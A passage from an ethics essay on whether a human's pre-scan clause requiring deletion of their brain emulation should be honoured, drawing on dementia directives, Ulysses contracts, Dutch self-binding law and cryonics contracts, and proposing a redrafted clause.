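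Participants first considered a future in which this person had lost substantial mental abilities and then caught a fatal but treatable illness. They said whether they would want treatment for themselves or for the friend, while Robin's preference was set at random. After watching a thirty-second time-lapse film of nature, they read that many years had passed. The person now had Alzheimer's disease, generally did not recognise family members and wanted the opposite of the earlier choice. The person seemed happy in the cases where they now wanted treatment, and depressed where they now refused it. The table shows how many participants followed the present wish.

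| Person with dementia | Refused treatment earlier, now happy and wants it | Wanted treatment earlier, now depressed and refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 78% | 64% |
| The participant's best friend | 77% | 63% |
| The participant | 59% | 54% |

In every group, most participants followed the present wish, but they were more willing to hold their own future selves to the earlier decision than to hold a stranger to it. When that decision was to refuse treatment, 41% wanted their own refusal to stand, even though the story described their future self as happy, compared with 22% for the stranger's. Participants were also less likely to see their own future self as the true self. When the person had first refused treatment, those who thought the true self persisted were more likely to recommend treatment.

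The person who signs a clause and the people who must carry it out may therefore see it differently. An original who expects others to share their horror of a diminished life could be mistaken. But the study does not show who is right, and its design favours the present wish. The earlier choice was not in a signed document, and the patient's mood always matched what the patient now wanted, so some participants may have been responding to happiness or misery rather than to the wish itself. The study also concerned whether to treat an illness, and fewer people might support a directive that required somebody to end a contented person's life.

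The experiment is more relevant to situation B than to situation A. In situation A the mind is intact but the body is gone, so we can't infer from participants' judgments about Alzheimer's whether they would see the emulation as the original's true self.

### When the later party is competent

Dworkin's argument does not help an operator in situation A, as one of his own examples shows. A Jehovah's Witness signs a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion, even if he later begs for one out of weakness. When he is about to die, he begs for one. Dworkin thinks that if the man is still competent, the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are confident that he will be appalled the next day, because his plea is a fresh exercise of his autonomy. Dworkin thinks they should withhold it only if the man has become deranged.

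An operator might say that the emulation still agrees with the clause and objects only because it is afraid now that deletion is near. Dworkin's example covers this case too, since he counts at least some failures to live up to one's convictions as exercises of autonomy.

*Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) defends the earlier self using Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order volition, a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. For example, a smoker who craves a cigarette may want to act on the wish to quit instead. The paper gives priority to the earlier preferences in most cases, and particularly when the patient can no longer form such volitions or meaningfully reject their old values. This defence has the same limit, because the emulation in situation A can still do both.

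The clause could override a competent refusal only if it worked as a self-binding directive, which is an instruction to disregard its author's later refusal. Such directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the Greek hero who ordered his men to ignore his commands while they sailed past the Sirens.

Such directives appeal most to people with episodic mental illness. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells a case that the *Hastings Center Report* published in 1982. A man known as J.S. agreed to try an experimental medication but later refused to continue. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override the refusal, so the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his antipsychotic medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

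The argument for enforcing the earlier decision is based on the future of people in J.S.'s position. Someone in a manic episode may understand enough to refuse treatment competently, then spend years living with the resulting debts and broken friendships. Because they will bear these consequences, carers can respect their autonomy by helping them shape their life over time, even if this means overriding what they want today. This is a good argument for a few weeks of treatment, but it fails for deletion because a deleted emulation has no later life to shape and can never say whether the operator was right to ignore its objection.

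Supporters of self-binding also point out that capacity comes in degrees. A patient may meet the threshold both when signing a directive and when later objecting to it, but have thought more clearly when signing. The same could be true of an emulation in a panic, but a healthy emulation may be as capable as the original was.

Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, proposes that a person has authority to bind their later self only to the extent that their earlier will expresses the values they still hold better than their later will does. This test does not depend on what happens afterwards, and it is the most promising principle for an operator in situation A. If the emulation believes that designing weapons is worse than dying, says so, and refuses deletion only because it is terrified, the clause might express its values better than its refusal does.

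Even so, the operator would have to prove this about a competent emulation that disagrees. Since the scan, the emulation may have formed friendships that no one could have considered when the clause was written. If the operator can stop giving it weapons to design, deleting it is not necessary to respect its values.

*Binding Future Selves* (2014) observes that in contract law, courts normally enforce promises even when the promisor has had a change of heart, but have hesitated on matters of great personal significance. It begins with *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, in which the highest court of Massachusetts refused to enforce a couple's agreement about frozen embryos against a husband who no longer wanted to become a father. The article argues against automatically favouring the later self. But if a court will not make a man a parent against his present wishes, it would have even more reason not to enforce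 his earlier decision to die.

### The Dutch self-binding declaration

Dutch law lets people bind themselves in advance to compulsory mental health care. In a *zelfbindingsverklaring*, or self-binding declaration, they set out what care they may be given even if they resist it at the time, in what circumstances and for how long. Someone with recurring psychosis might ask in advance to be admitted to a clinic if they stop sleeping and start giving away their savings.

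Under the earlier rules, published in the official gazette (Staatsblad, 2006), the patient and a hospital psychiatrist drew up the declaration together, and the treatment could last no more than six weeks. If the patient did not cooperate when the time came, a judge had to authorise the treatment. The present rules are in the Dutch government's *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), which has been in force since 2020 and makes compulsory care a last resort.

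Slabbers writes in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* that an independent psychiatrist must confirm that a person has capacity when making the declaration. The declaration does not authorise treatment by itself. A judge must still issue a care authorisation specifying the care that staff may give without consent, according to the official brochure from Dwang in de zorg.

An operator could not rely on this model in situation A, because a person with capacity can change or withdraw their declaration at any time. The explanatory memorandum to a draft amendment on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation site, describes the declaration as a way to take account of people's wishes when they can no longer state them. It also restates the general principle that carers follow a competent patient's wishes unless the patient's life is in acute danger or other people face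 serious risks, and neither exception would justify deleting a healthy emulation.

The declaration would not authorise deletion in situation B either. The law's closed list of the kinds of compulsory care does not include ending the patient's life. According to the memorandum, the declaration should help people regain control of their own lives as soon as possible, whereas deletion would remove any chance of that.

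The draft would make the declaration easier to use by shortening the court procedure and allowing temporary care before the judge decides. It is stricter about patients who show neither agreement nor resistance, for instance because of catatonia. Carers would have to treat them as if they were resisting, so nobody could give them compulsory care without formal authorisation. A similar rule for emulations would stop an operator from treating a suspended emulation's silence as consent.

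The closest equivalent to the Dutch declaration would be a clause that lets engineers, with a judge's permission, suspend a damaged emulation for a few weeks and try to repair it even if it objects. If the repair worked, the emulation could say afterwards whether they had been right to override it.

### Consent to the scan

One argument for the clause, which has no counterpart in medicine, is that the original agreed to be scanned only if the operator would honor it. If the scan was fatal, the original gave up whatever remained of their life relying on that promise. An operator that accepts the brain and then ignores the clause has broken its word on a matter of life and death.

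Breaking the promise to delete the emulation is a serious wrong, and returning the brain cannot undo it. But the operator made that promise, and keeping it would harm the emulation. Suppose a woman donates an egg on the strict condition that the child be raised in her religion, and the clinic ignores that condition. She has a real complaint against the clinic, but it gives nobody a right to harm the child.

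Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare uploading with the Human Genome Project, whose donors could not later withdraw their DNA from the public database. They ask, but do not answer, whether a donor could retract an upload once the emulation "is functioning as a separate individual". They foresee donors who regret the decision but cannot have the emulation switched off because ethical regulation forbids it, and they want volunteers to understand their options before anyone is scanned.

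The original's condition carries the most weight before any emulation has run. An operator that may be unable to honour the condition should say so before the scan, when the original can still refuse. If the scan exists but nobody has run it, the operator should not start an emulation on terms the original rejected.

People might stop volunteering to be emulated if operators break promises to delete their emulations. Operators should take that risk seriously, but they could protect trust by warning volunteers beforehand that they will not delete an emulation that wants to live.

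### Whether the emulation owes its existence to the clause

Without the deletion clause, the original would have refused the scan and the emulation would never have existed. An operator could therefore argue that the emulation has no grounds for complaint, because it has gained some years of life and deletion ends them on the agreed terms.

Someone who is created on certain terms is not bound by them. Suppose a couple has a child only because a rich relative offers to pay for everything, on condition that someone painlessly kills the child at thirty. The child has thirty good years and would not have had them without the agreement, but the agreement still does not permit the killing. At thirty, the choice is between dying and going on living, and it no longer matters that the child might never have been born.

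The operator will object that the emulation remembers signing, whereas the child never agreed to anything. But if that memory makes the emulation the person who signed, then that person is competent and has changed their mind. If it does not, then the emulation, like the child, never agreed.

The terms of creation could still limit what others must provide. If the contract promised ten years of computing time, the operator may not have to pay for an eleventh. But because the operator created someone so dependent, it would surely have to help find another host. If nobody would pay, the operator could suspend the emulation. Running out of money would not justify erasing the stored state, which costs little to keep.

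### Protecting the original from exploitation

The strongest argument specific to emulation is that the deletion clause protects the original from having a copy exploited. Someone could make an emulation work without rest, question it about family secrets or use it to build things the original always opposed. Nobody can copy a patient with dementia and exploit the copies in many places at once. A person who dies in the scan cannot intervene later, so an instruction signed beforehand is one of the few defences they have.

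If the clause is meant to spare the emulation, the emulation in situation A can say what it wants, and it would prefer that the work end. Deleting it would harm it again, and more seriously than before.

The original might also have been protecting their own values. Under Dworkin's account of critical interests, this could matter even after death. A lifelong pacifist, for example, has an interest in their mind not designing weapons. Moving the emulation to an operator that will not give it such work serves that interest as well as deletion does, unless the emulation has changed its views and freely chooses the work. The original's complaint would then resemble that of a pacifist whose daughter joins the army, which may be painful but gives nobody authority over her life.

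A clause requiring deletion could also deter abuse, because an operator that stands to lose a valuable emulation has a reason to treat it well. But the threat works only if somebody is willing to carry it out, and doing so would kill the victim of the abuse. Transferring the emulation to a trustee and fining the operator would cost the operator at least as much. Some operators might welcome a duty to delete an abused emulation, because it would eliminate a witness.

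The argument keeps most of its force when rescue is impossible. A thief might be running a stolen copy in constant agony on machines that nobody can reach, so that the original's family can only send a signal that erases the copy. They cannot ask the copy what it wants, but a clause signed by someone with the same character and memories would be good evidence that it would want to be erased. Another emulation of the same person, with a shared past up to the theft, could give even better evidence. But if the copy got a message out asking them to wait, they should wait.

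## How to write a clause that could be honoured

In situation C, nobody has run the scan, so destroying it overrides no present objection and the central conflict of the 2016 case does not arise. A pre-scan deletion clause should therefore settle as much as possible before the first run, but the example clause settles nothing by then.

Companies that preserve brains already take instructions of this kind, though they concern bodies and not scans.

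### Conditional cremation

Nectome, an Oregon company, offers to preserve people chemically straight after a medically assisted death, in the hope that someone can revive them later. Its founder, Song, uses the term "conditional cremation" for a promise to cremate preserved clients in circumstances they have specified.

Nectome plans to interview each client beforehand and record their wishes. The main trigger for cremation is that the company expects to lose control of the bodies, for instance because they will be confiscated under a new law. A merger would not count if the merged company promised to respect the clients' wishes. Clients can add other conditions, or ask Nectome to hand their bodies over to relatives or another organisation instead. About half of the people Nectome has talked to want cremation in some circumstances, and the rest want to stay preserved whatever happens.

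Nectome itself would decide whether the trigger had occurred. It would have to act on a prediction, because it cannot cremate a body that somebody has already taken. Song thinks the arrangement reduces a client's risk to about what living people face at the time, including the risk of disasters too sudden for anyone to react to. As of April 2026, the company had not preserved its first client, so it had never had to judge a borderline case.

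The same promise would be harder to keep for a scan. A body is in one place, but a thief can copy a scan and leave the original file untouched, so the custodian might not know it had lost control of the scan.

### What cryonics members write into their papers

Alcor, a non-profit in Arizona, stores people at very low temperatures after their legal death. Members record their choices in its *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* and can change them at any time by signing a new form, which takes effect once Alcor accepts it.

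Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* leave the interpretation of those choices to Alcor. Alcor promises to make good-faith efforts to follow them but keeps "sole and absolute discretion". Except in cases of wilful misconduct, it may stop preserving a member "without regard for" the member's stated preferences and conditions. It owes members no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put their interests first). It can also amend the agreement on thirty days' written notice, which is little use to a member already in storage. Disputes go to binding arbitration in Arizona.

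Alcor wants this much control because its staff have to act quickly after a death and relatives sometimes try to stop them. But the arrangement has caused distrust. One applicant did not want preservation after a severe brain injury, such as a bullet wound, and wanted a spouse to decide doubtful cases. By the applicant's account, the wording that came back was a request for Alcor to preserve whatever brain tissue it could recover, however bad the damage, and it gave Alcor's board sole authority to decide whether any conditions applied.

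Instructions about revival are less common. *Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) suggests that Alcor provide forms on which members can state whether they would accept revival as an emulation, since nobody can ask them once they are cryopreserved. An organisation called LifePact had already drafted a "reanimation directive".

One cryonicist who publicly drafted instructions for their own revival asked not to be revived if the emulation would have to run on software that nobody outside the company could inspect, fearing that someone could hijack it through a hidden flaw. A critic replied that the distinction between open and closed software might mean little by then, and that the draft should ask only for the revived person to be free to decide, including about ending their own life. The cryonicist's answer to the first point was to explain the reasons behind each request, so that a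 future reader could work out what the author would have wanted in an unforeseen situation. A deletion clause would also benefit from explaining its reasons.

### Redrafting the example clause

An original who fears that the emulation will be given unwelcome work can require, as a condition of starting it, that the operator agree in writing to let it refuse any task and move to another operator. A third party can check whether that agreement exists, but nobody can be sure what work the original "would have refused".

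Damage is harder to check in advance. Merkle proposes building two emulations of the same volunteer, one from recordings of nerve impulses during life and one from a scan of the preserved brain, and comparing them as data without running the second. A closer match would mean that preservation and scanning had lost less. The recordings would require microscopic robots that do not exist, but engineers could make cruder comparisons with the recordings they had.

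The clause also has to define the first run. Engineers have to run at least some of the model to tune it, but if they run the whole brain, even for a minute, there may already be somebody who could object. Merkle faces a similar problem with preserved tissue and would allow tests on separate cubes of one cubic millimetre, which are too small to be conscious. The redraft lets engineers test small parts separately but counts any run of the whole brain as the first run.

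Once the emulation is running, the clause needs a trigger that other people can observe. The redraft applies only if the emulation recognises none of the children by face, voice or shared memories at three meetings a month apart. The emulation must also be in lasting distress, because a Dutch physician could not act on the lost ability alone. If the children have died, the meetings cannot happen and this part of the clause lapses, which seems right for an emulation that may outlive them by centuries.

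Suspension then replaces deletion, because it ends the distress and leaves repair possible. Merkle would let the operator erase the data, with the volunteer's prior consent, if a test run of an emulation fails within seconds or minutes. If it fails over weeks or months, Merkle says the operator should store the emulation until someone can restore it to health. The redraft keeps the data in both cases, because storage costs little and a few minutes is long enough for an emulation to object.

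Even suspension should wait until two independent assessors have found that the emulation cannot decide about its own future. An emulation that can decide may ask for suspension itself, so the clause is unnecessary in that case.

An objection from an emulation that has lost capacity would also stop the process. This goes further than Dutch law, but the original is free to ask for more protection than the law requires. Even a confused "no" counts against suspension, because nobody can guarantee that a suspension will end. The trustee must tell the emulation first, so that an operator can't avoid objections by acting in secret. The redraft also bans putting an incapacitated emulation to work, so that an operator has less to gain from training it to object.

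The decision should belong to somebody who gains nothing from it. If Alcor finds that it cannot continue preserving a member, the remaining funds go to the member's estate, another beneficiary or Alcor itself, depending on the member's instructions. Some of the people involved could therefore profit from ending the preservation. The redraft appoints a trustee with no such interest and gives any leftover money to an unrelated charity. The trustee could also hold the only key to an encrypted scan. The operator then could not start an emulation early, and the trustee could make every encrypted copy unreadable by destroying the key.

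Finally, the clause must explicitly let the emulation revoke it. Alcor requires members who want to cancel to send a registered letter with two witnesses, who swear that the member seems competent and that they themselves have no financial interest. Those formalities make sense when cancelling means giving up a chance of survival. Revoking a deletion clause keeps someone alive, so the emulation should be able to do it by telling anyone, without waiting for the operator to accept a form.

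The power must also be enforceable. Alcor's agreement gives rights only to the member, Alcor and anyone to whom they may transfer the agreement, so an emulation that a court considered a different person from the member might have no rights under a similar contract. The redraft lets the trustee enforce the clause on the emulation's behalf.

### The two clauses side by side

| Subject | Original clause | Redrafted clause |
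|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | Nothing | "Nobody may run a model of my whole brain until my trustee confirms that engineers have found no serious damage, and that the operator has agreed in writing to let my emulation refuse any task and move elsewhere. If my trustee expects to lose control of the scan before then and cannot move it somewhere safe, erase every copy." |
| Recognising the children | "If my emulation can no longer recognise my children … delete it." | "I would find it unbearable to live in distress without knowing my children. My trustee may suspend my emulation until someone can repair it if it recognises none of them by face, voice or shared memories at three meetings a month apart, is in lasting distress that nobody can relieve, and cannot decide about its own future. Two independent assessors must confirm this." |
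| Work | "… or is put to work I would have refused, delete it." | "If my emulation refuses a task, the operator must stop assigning it. Nobody may make my emulation work while it cannot decide for itself." |
| Objections | Nothing | "My trustee must tell my emulation before suspending it. If it objects in words or behaviour, my trustee must stop, go on trying to relieve its distress, and wait six months before proposing suspension again." |
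| Who decides | Nothing | "My trustee and the assessors may not be my heirs, have any stake in the operator, or gain from a decision under this clause. Any money left over goes to an unrelated charity." |
| Revocation | Nothing | "Once my emulation has run, nobody may delete it or my scan on my authority. While it can decide for itself, it may change or cancel this clause by telling anyone. My trustee may enforce its rights." |

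The last row protects the scan as well as the emulation, because after the first run the scan is a backup that could help engineers repair the emulation.

| Situation | Result under the original clause | Result under the redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| A: healthy emulation that objects | The work trigger has occurred, so the clause calls for deletion. | The emulation can refuse the work, change operators and cancel the clause. Nobody may delete it on the original's authority. |
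| B: damaged emulation that says "not now" | The recognition trigger has occurred, so the clause calls for deletion. | Nothing happens unless the assessors find lasting distress. Even then, "not now" stops the suspension for six months. |
| C: scan that has never run | The clause does not apply, and the operator may start an emulation on any terms. | Nobody may start an emulation until both conditions are met. The trustee erases the scan only if it is about to fall into other hands. |

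The redraft still depends on the law. If a court treats the emulation as the operator's property, a trustee could perhaps enforce the contract, but it would not bind a thief who never signed it.

### What the original gives up

An original who signs the redraft can no longer be sure that anyone will delete a competent emulation. A pacifist's emulation, for example, can refuse to design weapons, but it can also change its views and volunteer, and nobody can then use the clause to stop it. Someone who cannot accept this risk should refuse the scan, or set conditions for the first run so strict that it may never happen.

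Under the redraft, the original also loses control over a contented emulation that no longer recognises the children. The emulation would go on living, whereas the example clause would have required its deletion, which might have spared the family some pain.

The redraft could also leave an emulation in agony for as long as it keeps saying "not now", although its carers must keep trying to relieve its suffering. But the redraft limits only what people may do on the original's authority, so a guardian or court could still order an emergency suspension for the emulation's own sake.

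A healthy emulation that agrees with the original could restore some of what the redraft gives up by writing its own directive.

### Whether erasing an unrun scan ends a life

For people who regard preservation as a pause in a life, erasing an unrun scan may also end a person. Merkle describes an emulation that is not running as "simply data", which cannot feel pain, but also writes that losing a scan after the tissue is gone would leave the scanned person dead. These two claims are compatible, because a patient under deep anaesthesia also feels nothing and can still be killed.

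Song strengthens the objection with an example from surgery. In some heart and brain operations, surgeons cool the patient to about 16°C and stop the circulation for up to an hour. The patient's brain activity ceases, yet long-term memories survive. Song concludes that the structure of the brain is enough to preserve a person. If so, an original whose brain structure survives in a scan may be in much the same position as the surgical patient, but for longer.

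The strength of the objection depends on whether the emulation would be the original person or somebody new. If it would be somebody new, erasing the scan only prevents a person from coming into existence. If it would be the original, erasing the scan ends a paused life, but at that person's own request, and they have had no chance to change their mind since. This resembles a patient's advance refusal of resuscitation, except that the patient dies of an illness, whereas the trustee destroys the only thing that could bring the person back. If the scan counted as a patient, the Dutch euthanasia rules would not permit erasing it, because a stored scan is not suffering.

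This is a good reason not to erase a scan early. As long as the trustee controls the scan, leaving it unrun protects the original from misuse just as well as destroying it would. The redraft therefore has no expiry date and allows erasure only as a last resort. The trustee should first look for another custodian and warn the people closest to the original. Alcor makes a similar commitment in case it runs out of money, with ninety days' notice to contacts the member has named.

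The trustee could still be wrong about the danger, and nobody could undo the mistake. Someone who would rather risk misuse than lose the chance of revival should leave out the sentence about erasing the scan.
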